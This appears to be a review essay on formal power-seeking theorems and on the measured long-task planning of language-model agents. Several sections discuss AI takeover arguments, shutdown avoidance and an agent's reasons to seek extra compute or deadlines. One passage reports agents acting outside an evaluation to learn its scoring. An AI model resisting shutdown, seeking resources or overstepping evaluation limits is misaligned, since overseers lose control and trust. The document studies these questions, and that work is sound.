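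The theorem compares how many goals favour each direction, so a robot with a particular goal may still do better on the left. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the left-hand places with those of the right-hand places makes right better, because the robot can do everything there that it could do on the left. Swapping again restores the original rewards, so every reward function that favours left has its own partner that favours right. The robot can also stay in the second room on the right, an option with no counterpart on the left. Therefore, among all the ways of assigning a given set of rewards to the places, at least as many favour right as favour left, and for some sets of rewards, more favour right.

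The general condition is that the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other, once certain states are swapped. Turner and colleagues concede that exact copies are hard to find. Their result requires less symmetry if the agent maximizes only its average reward in the very long run, because then only the places where it could end up matter. Shutdown is a single state the agent cannot leave, while staying on usually leaves it several places to end up, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

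The tendency disappears at γ = 0. The robot then goes wherever the next reward is highest, and left and right are equally likely to offer the higher reward. A robot with γ = 0.9 would choose the same way if it planned only one step ahead and used the same value estimate for every state beyond that step.

### Where the proof uses optimality

The argument relies on optimality in its definition of power and its pairing of reward functions, but not in the counting itself. The definition of power averages the value of the best policy for each goal, whether or not the agent could find that policy. The pairing works because an optimal agent swaps its behaviour when the rewards are swapped.

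Optimal agents do not always tend to move to the more powerful state. Turner and colleagues show this with one of two counterexamples that also appear in Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). One action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The more powerful state gives access to one extra place to end up, but going through it is a detour for most goals. Power is an average, so a large benefit for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many.

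The other tempting conclusion is that a state with more power in the formal sense gives a real agent more power. Suppose an agent with a simulator of its world can choose among $10^{10^{10}}$ actions at every step. In state A, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In state B, one action leads to a second-best-kept secret of a final state, one leads to another equally well hidden, and all the rest lead to a third. Trying actions at random in the simulator will soon reveal both final states beyond A, but practically never the two hidden ones beyond B. If rewards are random between 0 and 1, the power of each state is:

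| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Agent that hasn't found the hidden actions | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery. There is a policy under which you buy the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win. They therefore also define power relative to the policies an agent can find, and under that definition the limited agent seeks power by going to A.

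### Agents that choose less than perfectly

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality and requires only that the decision procedure be *retargetable*. Suppose the procedure has an adjustable setting, such as a utility function, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed rearrangement turns every setting that makes it favour A into one that makes it favour B. If there are *n* such rearrangements and they never produce the same setting twice, then, among all rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many make the procedure favour B as make it favour A.

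One example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three outcomes. The player can die immediately to a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. An agent that maximises utility dies in the two cases where death has a utility of 10, and survives in the other four.

The definition also covers noisy choosers and the satisficers that Simon described. Suppose a noisy chooser takes the best outcome 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, while a satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5. Their chances of survival are:

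| Utility of death | Maximiser | Noisy chooser | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The averages agree because each rule distinguishes outcomes only by their utilities, and the agent survives in two of the three outcomes. An agent that ignored the utilities and chose at random would also survive two thirds of the time. Turner and Tadepalli count random choice as retargetable too. This makes the theorem very general, but the tendency by itself isn't evidence of planning. Planning connects the outcome more closely to the agent's goal.

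For a trained AI system, Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability as a property of the training process, with the reward function as the setting and the trained system's behaviour as the outcome. A real system meets this description only if changing the reward redirects its behaviour towards the larger set of outcomes, and the changed reward is one of those under consideration. The system needn't adopt the reward as its goal. A program that presses the same button whatever its reward fails the first condition. So does a learner too weak to get past the first room of a game, if the outcomes in question lie in later rooms. Inconsistent errors, which the next section examines in language models, could also make a system hard to direct towards outcomes that need many correct steps.

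Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable. That seems likely, since people want systems they can direct to many tasks. But the theorem is based on a count of possible settings, and designers don't choose settings at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may still be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

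### When power predicts a choice

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks what an observer can predict about an agent while knowing almost nothing about its goals. The agent maximises expected utility in a finite decision tree. The observer assumes that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, that any other pattern of utilities is possible, and that each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite.

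In this theory, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If position A allows everything that position B does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose A than B. If A extends the agent's options in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose A, and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival often fits this pattern, because a surviving agent could usually do nothing and produce the same outcomes as if it had died.

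Most real choices are harder to rank, because each action closes off something that another leaves open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1 expects a utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. An observer therefore can't tell which option the agent will prefer without knowing something about its goals.

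The prediction of power-seeking is much firmer if the agent has a good chance of gaining *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser can do better than that, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. But if AI systems remain among many competitors and none can get close to absolute power, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

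An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings any other suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He argues that the usual arguments do not establish the third claim, which is needed to conclude that power-seeking would lead to catastrophe.

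Tarsney considers agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power. He suggests that, to an observer who knows nothing about an agent, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking, so power-seeking might still be the more probable choice. Designers know more than this observer because they train systems towards particular aims. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how reliably training instils scruples about seeking power, which none of these theorems can settle.

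### Long routes to power

Modeling a limited agent as a perfect-foresight planner overestimates its power-seeking in one way and underestimates it in another. The overestimate arises because the perfect-foresight planner finds every route to power, however long. Even if only one of an agent's $10^{30}$ possible plans leads to some powerful position, the planner follows that plan whenever it is worthwhile. A limited agent will probably never consider it, just as the agent with the simulator never finds the hidden actions.

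In his thesis, Turner warns against taking the argument from computational hardness too far. He imagines someone in 1940 claiming that Hitler couldn't conquer the world because his supply lines would pose NP-hard problems. Turner argues that people pursue power without solving such problems exactly, and worst-case results leave room for good approximate plans. This shows that long routes to power can be feasible, but not how often a particular agent will find one.

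A limited agent may also take the first steps towards a distant outcome without foreseeing it. The courier who planned one step ahead still charged her van because her cut-off estimate for a full battery was high. An agent that has learned similarly high estimates for money or computing power could acquire them without knowing how it will use them. A short planning horizon is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't seek resources, unless one also knows its cut-off estimates.

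### Reasons that only a limited agent has

The perfect-foresight model can also miss some power-seeking, because its planner has no reason to want more computing power, more time or the chance to change its mind, while a limited agent may want all three. This is mostly an inference from the simulator problem, though two sources support part of it. Turner and colleagues note that limited agents gain power by improving the policies they can find, and Tarsney's argument about information also applies to improvements in an agent's own thinking.

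In the simulator problem, a machine three times as fast would reduce the payoff lost to each step from 0.006 to 0.002 and raise the agent's average net payoff from 0.615 to 0.720. The agent should be willing to give up as much as 0.105 per problem for the faster machine, while a planner with unlimited computation would give up nothing. Time is also valuable to the limited agent but not to the unlimited planner. As the previous section showed, waiting until each step takes less from the payoff can be worth up to 0.145 to the limited agent.

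Reversible choices are valuable for a similar reason. Suppose the agent must choose a plan today, before it can run any steps, but will be given the result of the full simulation tomorrow. If today's choice is final, it takes the safe plan and gets 0.6. If it can switch tomorrow, it averages 0.8. Being able to switch is therefore worth 0.2 to this agent, but nothing to the perfect-foresight planner, which already chooses correctly today.

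This differs from how optimal agents keep options open in the theorem. The robot at the junction goes right when its favourite room is there, and it has no use for the other room. Only an observer who doesn't know the robot's goal sees a preference for options. A limited robot might want both rooms available because it hasn't yet worked out which is better.

The two errors needn't cancel out. Together they suggest that a limited agent is less likely than a perfect planner to carry out an elaborate plan to gain control over people, and more likely to seek extra computing power or a later deadline when it can get them in a step or two. Its preference for reversible choices could make it resist a permanent shutdown, but would also give it a reason not to seize power in a way it couldn't undo.

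### Unpredictability and long-range plans

More computation may not help much if the future is inherently hard to predict. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, compare long-range strategy to weather forecasting. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but their advantage shrinks further ahead, until even the best forecast is little better than a rule of thumb. If companies and countries are similarly chaotic, superior intelligence is most useful for medium-range planning.

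Barak and Edelman add that people will also have AI help. An AI system can have short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing software to a specification, and people can judge each piece of work on its merits. So the contest that matters is between AI systems with long-term goals and people assisted by AI systems with short-term ones. They doubt that an AI chief executive would have much advantage over a human one with AI engineers and advisers.

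Part of their evidence is a set of cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors averaged 7.4, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, which suggests that long-range decisions don't require the highest scores. But chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, so ability may matter more as the job gets bigger. Human scores also cover a narrow range, so they are weak evidence about a system far outside it.

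Barak and Edelman also argue that long tasks are hard to train on. If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 1.5% of 40-step attempts get far enough to earn a reward. Since they wrote, AI systems have learned to complete software tasks that take people many hours, so this obstacle now looks less severe, though tasks that take years may still be out of reach of such training.

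One reader commented under the essay that an AI system has to find only one long-range strategy with a large advantage, so the essay would have to show that none exists. This is a fair objection to the confidence of the title, but an argument about what is likely needn't exclude every exception. Another reader disputed the division between short-term and long-term work, pointing out that Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and that good software engineers also plan well ahead.

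Other critics have replied that resources and technology, unlike the weather, can accumulate for a long time. An agent that can't predict the distant future may still know that it will be better off with more of them. The courier can't predict which roads will be closed next week, but she can be fairly sure that a charged van will help. Unpredictability therefore counts more against intricate long plans than against the pursuit of generally useful resources.

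Critics also point out that an AI system with no advantage in long plans could rely on short ones, such as breaking into a computer network. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents that had acted outside an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how it was scored. A single case like this can show that agents sometimes overstep their limits for a narrow, immediate purpose, but not how often they do or whether they would also pursue power over a longer period.

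## How language-model agents behave on long tasks

A language-model agent repeatedly writes out some reasoning, takes an action such as editing a file, and reads the result, until it decides that it has finished. On a long task, it may fail because it doesn't look far enough ahead, misjudges how long to think, or carries out a good plan badly. Theories of planning mostly leave out the last kind of failure. Measurements of agents rarely separate these causes, so many measurements fit more than one model of planning.

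### How long a task agents can complete

METR now bases a system's task time horizon on a suite of 228 tasks, and each system typically attempts each task eight times. As METR (2026) explains, the fitted curve of success against human time is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% task time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same two numbers fix every other horizon. The 80% horizon, for instance, is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

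In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest 50% horizon, at 11 hours 59 minutes. More recent systems have reached METR's 16-hour limit for reliable measurement. METR's suite has few good tasks near that length. None is longer than 30 hours, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It estimated the rest, and about one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four.

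Changes unrelated to planning can move a system's horizon by hours. In one check, METR counted all of Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes, including those that had failed. This could only raise its success rate, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve fitted to the data became steeper. When METR instead left out the public tasks, the horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public machine-learning research tasks.

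Neither adjustment changes the system's planning horizon. A long task time horizon is equally consistent with a perfect-foresight planner and with an agent that has a short planning horizon but good cut-off estimates.

### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation of METR's original results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task requires. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task:

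$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

The 50% horizon, $T_{50}$, is the agent's half-life. If $T_{50}$ is one hour, the agent completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The model fixes the ratio between any two horizons, so the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times $T_{50}$, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of $T_{50}$.

Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that an agent must succeed at all of them, and that current agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks at the 1.5-hour mark and more than 20% at 12 hours. If they had failed at a constant rate, they would have completed only about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours. Ord gives this prediction as 6.25%, so the gap is larger than he thought. As he notes, the gap might exist only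 because the data combine people of different abilities.

The predicted ratio was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system at the time, whose horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. It was less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. On its original suite, METR estimated that system's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The confidence interval for the 50% horizon was very wide, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, but even its lower bound implies an 80% horizon of 35 minutes.

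This is weaker evidence against Ord's model than it looks, because both horizons come from one fitted curve and their ratio depends only on the curve's slope, β. A ratio of 0.322 requires a β of about 1.22, but the figures for Opus 4.5 imply about 0.58. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's method made every curve slightly too shallow, which lowered the 80% horizons and, for strong systems, raised the 50% horizons. A few failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. When METR counted those failures as successes for Opus 4.6, the ratio rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2.

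METR also fitted other reasonable curves to recent systems' results. These gave 50% horizons up to 35% lower and 80% horizons up to 100% higher. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.5, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be 0.29, close to Ord's prediction, though a single curve might not produce both changes.

If the failure rate really were constant, that would be evidence that agents don't replan well, because a good receding-horizon planner should repair many of its earlier mistakes. It would not show how far ahead the agent plans, since errors could be independent from step to step whether the agent plans one step ahead or a hundred.

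### Does the failure rate change during a task?

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant rate after reading an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $k$ is 1, falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every system. According to Ord, they clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with about 0.37 for people.

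With $k$ = 0.6, the implied 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, about halfway between 93 and 27 on a log scale. Ord expected this system to have a more human-like $k$, which would have explained the gap between its two horizons, and was puzzled that the estimate was similar to those for other agents. He also notes that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Nobody can therefore say with confidence how long a task an agent can complete almost every time.

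Success curves like METR's can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. Zhao (2026) proves this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, and Ord had raised the possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. A falling failure rate would matter for theories of planning because it could mean that agents learn about a problem as they work, or that the hardest choices come early.

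An agent's failure rate can appear to fall over the course of long tasks even when it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours. The agent completes 73% of one-hour tasks, which suggests a failure rate of 27% in the first hour. It completes 36% of eight-hour tasks and 25% of sixteen-hour tasks, which suggests a failure rate of only about 4% per hour between hours 8 and 16. The apparent rate falls because nearly all the long tasks that the agent completes are easy ones.

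Zhao avoids this problem by using repeated attempts. If the failure rate within each task is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty. This also holds for averages over a mixture, provided the mixture is the same at every length. In the example above, both probabilities are 58%. If the failure rate rises during a task, two successes at one hour should be as likely as one success at a task shorter than two hours, or longer than two hours if the rate falls.

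In METR's public data, Zhao finds no system whose 95% interval is consistent only with a falling rate. For the five strongest systems in the original suite, the intervals from attempts made at different times are all consistent only with a rising rate. Results are less stable in the larger suite, where nine of the ten strongest systems show a rising rate in the main analysis, but none does when Zhao includes only tasks with measured human times.

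Even the clearest results have another possible explanation. A four-hour task may differ from a one-hour task in more than length, and difficulty for an AI system may grow faster than the time people need. METR never observes the same task at several lengths, so its data can't separate this explanation from errors that build up during a task. Zhao's paper is also a single-author preprint, AI assistants did much of its derivation and coding, and its results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. The safest conclusion is that METR's data don't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work.

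### Making a plan and carrying it out

A courier who is given a perfect route can still take a wrong turn. If she takes each turn correctly 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the delivery, she has an even chance of completing a route of 69 turns. A second courier who is right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing 693 turns. Someone who saw only the results might think the second courier plans ten times as far ahead, although both are just following the route they were given.

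*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies execution as a separate ability, using a synthetic task to test both ordinary language models and models that reason before they answer. Zhao cites it as the kind of controlled experiment that can address how errors develop within a task, which METR's data can't do. An agent that sees its own earlier errors might become more likely to make new ones, or it might notice them and recover. Zhao suggests deliberately inserting errors to find out which happens.

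An agent can fail a long task because it makes errors in execution, so failure alone doesn't show that it planned poorly. Wang and colleagues found that lookahead improved the choices of language-model agents on graph questions, which shows that poor planning causes some failures. But a better planner with unreliable execution may still fail at most long tasks. More reliable execution can also let a system complete longer tasks without planning further ahead, so the rise in METR's figures doesn't by itself show that agents have become better planners.

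### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that fails a task ten times may make the same mistake every time or a different one each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure the difference by splitting an AI system's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

*Bias* is how far the system's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers vary around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

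For programming tasks, they record which tests the system's code passes. Suppose there are four tests. One agent always fails only the last test, while another fails one test at random on each attempt. Both have an error of 0.25. The first agent's error is all bias, so its incoherence is zero. The second passes each test 75% of the time, so its squared bias is 0.25², or 0.0625, its variance is 0.1875, and its incoherence is 0.1875/0.25, or 75%.

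Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, real software bugs to fix, and questions about how an AI system would behave in situations relevant to safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question.

The systems were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since systems reason for longer about harder questions, Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were considerably more incoherent than those with less, although the two groups were about equally accurate. On software tasks, the same was true of the number of actions.

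This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. A system may reason for longer than usual because its reasoning is already confused. When Hägele and colleagues gave the systems larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every system except Sonnet 4. They think larger budgets may help a system backtrack and correct its errors.

Coherence did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error came from inconsistency.

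Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when a system's behaviour becomes less erratic. If squared bias falls from 0.20 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04, incoherence doubles from 33% to 67%.

Hägele and colleagues made o4-mini's answers to science questions more consistent by averaging them. They used 320 answers to each question and compared averages of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. But an agent can't average most actions in the world this way, because it can't undo one attempt before it makes the next.

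*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that, in METR's data, a system's attempts at a task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. This is compatible with the earlier finding of inconsistent errors because METR records only success or failure. An agent that fails a random test on each attempt would fail METR's task every time, even though most of its error is inconsistent.

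Limited computation doesn't by itself explain inconsistent errors. In the simulator problem, the program that runs ten steps and follows the signal always makes the same choice about the same simulation, so any error it makes on that simulation is all bias. A planner that relies on a small number of random simulations, such as Monte Carlo tree search, would vary between attempts, and averaging more simulations would make it steadier. The results therefore fit a planner that samples its reasoning better than one that follows a fixed calculation. They don't show whether the variation arises while the system evaluates its options or while it carries out its choice.

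Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems will cause something like industrial accidents more often than they will consistently pursue a wrong goal. Inconsistency would make it harder for an agent to complete a long and elaborate plan to gain power. But these tasks all had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues believe that training had not given the systems a seriously different objective. They worry that if the training objective is badly specified, bias would come to dominate as systems improve. The models also date from 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones.

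### Do agents think for the right amount of time?

An agent on a long task has to decide whether to check its work, start again or stop. Most language-model agents make these decisions in passing, as part of the work itself. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, built a *Meta-Reasoning Agent* that deliberates about them separately. A controller assigns work to other model calls or coding agents, the *workers*, in four stages:

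1. It assesses what the workers have produced and updates a short summary of progress.
2. It proposes several next computations, without considering how much of the budget is left.
3. It judges which of them is worth its cost.
4. It writes the workers' instructions and chooses which earlier results to show them, or it stops and submits an answer.

Judging the costs and benefits is an informal way of estimating the value of computation. For comparison, a *Direct Control Agent* uses the same workers but chooses each action in a single call that includes the whole history.

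Dahal and colleagues tested both agents with three leading models on 30 olympiad-style proofs (IMO ProofBench-Advanced), 120 visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), 507 long reasoning problems (LongCoT-mini), and 200 programs to rebuild from their documentation and a copy that the agent could run but not read (ProgramBench). Each agent could make up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, and the controller's own calls counted towards the limit. The scores, in percent, were:

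| Model and agent | Proofs | Puzzles | Long reasoning | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 82.7 | 77.5 | 53.5 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, meta-reasoning | 91.3 | 84.2 | 62.7 | 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5, direct | 93.3 | 75.8 | 64.7 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.5, meta-reasoning | 94.6 | 79.2 | 65.1 | 71.5 |
| Opus 4.8, direct | 78.0 | 77.5 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Opus 4.8, meta-reasoning | 80.2 | 80.0 | 66.5 | 67.2 |

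The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons. On ProgramBench it also beat two commercial coding agents that used the same models. OpenAI's Codex scored 58.0% with GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Code scored 65.5% with Opus 4.8.

Direct control often stopped early. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, it used only about 18% of the 1,200 calls it was allowed, and its score stayed near 64% whatever the budget. The Meta-Reasoning Agent's score rose from 64.1% with 400 calls to 71.5% with 1,200, so direct control missed improvements the model could make. Continuing for longer might not have found them, though. With Opus 4.8, direct control roughly doubled its calls from 376 to 768 as the budget grew, but its score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3%.

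Deliberating about what to do next can also do more harm than good. With 400 calls and Opus 4.8, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for direct control. It also did worse on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, where a first look at its attempts suggested that further checking had led it to abandon correct answers. This is the regress of metareasoning in practice, since the controller uses up calls that the workers could have used.

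These results don't show which agent thinks for the right amount of time, because the benchmark scores include no penalty for extra calls. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, the Meta-Reasoning Agent used at least 850 more calls than direct control to gain 7.8 points, or about 110 calls per point. With Opus 4.8, it used at least 300 more to gain 1.9 points, or about 160 per point. Whether either gain is worth it depends on the price of a call and the value of a point. Calls also differ in length, so the comparison doesn't hold computation exactly equal.

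With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the workers' confidence in their own proofs barely distinguished correct proofs from incorrect ones. Given one of each, it was higher for the correct proof 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The controller's verdicts ranked the correct proof higher 88% of the time. A metareasoning theory that assumes an agent knows how good its current answer is would fit the controller much better than the workers.

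The controller also relied on its own notes. Counting only items it looked up at least once, it read each of its notes 4.4 to 9.8 times on average on the puzzles and long reasoning problems, compared with 1.9 to 3.3 times for each of the workers' results. A planner with unlimited computation would not need such notes. But Dahal and colleagues changed the agent's memory, summaries and stages of deliberation all at once, so they can't tell which change raised the scores.

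### Too much planning

More computation can also make answers worse. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, gave seven language models, up to OpenAI's o1-mini, more and more computation on hard mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, both when the models searched deeper and when they took a majority vote among more lines of reasoning.

Li and colleagues explain this with a model in which every reasoning step adds some noise and amplifies the errors already present. The number of steps before errors exceed a tolerable level is roughly

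$$N \approx \frac{\ln\left(1 + (g^2 - 1)\,R\right)}{2\ln g}$$

where $g$ is the factor by which existing errors grow at each step, and $R$ is the total error that the reasoning can tolerate, divided by the noise added at each step. Suppose $R$ is 100. If errors only added up, the limit would be 100 steps. If they also grow by 5% at each step, it is about 25, and halving the noise raises it only to 31. This resembles the earlier finding that a planner with an unreliable world model does better with a short planning horizon.

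Halo, a proposed remedy for accumulated uncertainty, estimates that uncertainty from how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. When the estimate passes a threshold, the model summarises its reasoning, discards the rest and continues from the summary. Halo succeeded 76.4% of the time on RULER, a test that uses long texts, compared with about a third of that rate for AdaCoT, another adaptive method. Halo also used a third as much text as Tree of Thoughts, which searches over branching lines of reasoning.

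The decline with majority voting has a simpler possible explanation. Voting removes variance but leaves bias, as in the experiments of Hägele and colleagues. If a model picks the right one of two answers 40% of the time, a majority of three attempts is right 35% of the time and a majority of 31 about 13%. On a mixture of problems, adding votes could quickly improve accuracy on the easy ones and then slowly reduce it on the hard ones, even if no line of reasoning was too long. The decline with deeper search fits the theory of growing errors better. But neither result establishes a fixed limit for newer models, and Hägele and colleagues found that larger reasoning budgets improved accuracy.

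An agent that controls a robot has a further reason to limit its planning, because its surroundings can change while it plans. Liu, You and colleagues (2026), in *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, studied simulated robots and vehicles that use a language model to revise their plans. Each revision includes the history so far, so revisions get slower as the task goes on. In a navigation task, an agent with no limit on replanning always reached its goal, so its success rate did not show that it missed a 2.5-second deadline on 85.5% of its revisions.

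The BRACE controller allows a new plan only if something has triggered one, enough steps have passed since the last revision, and the agent has followed the current plan for a minimum time. It relaxes these rules after repeated failures. It also limits the length of the history, and a trained component removes the parts that seem least useful. In the navigation task, this pruning cut missed deadlines to 4.7% without reducing success. In a harder task, where robots had to manipulate objects together, agents that kept to a fixed plan failed, as did an agent that replanned without limits. BRACE succeeded 80.0% of the time and missed 4.6% of its deadlines.

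Perfect-foresight planners would never need to revise a plan, so the failure of fixed plans in the harder task counts against treating these agents as such planners. The failure of unlimited replanning is evidence against the simplest form of receding-horizon planning, which ignores the time each new plan takes. But BRACE doesn't calculate the value of another revision. Its designers set the waiting times and limits in advance, much as the dispatcher chose the courier's planning routine, and a different robot or a faster language model might need different settings.
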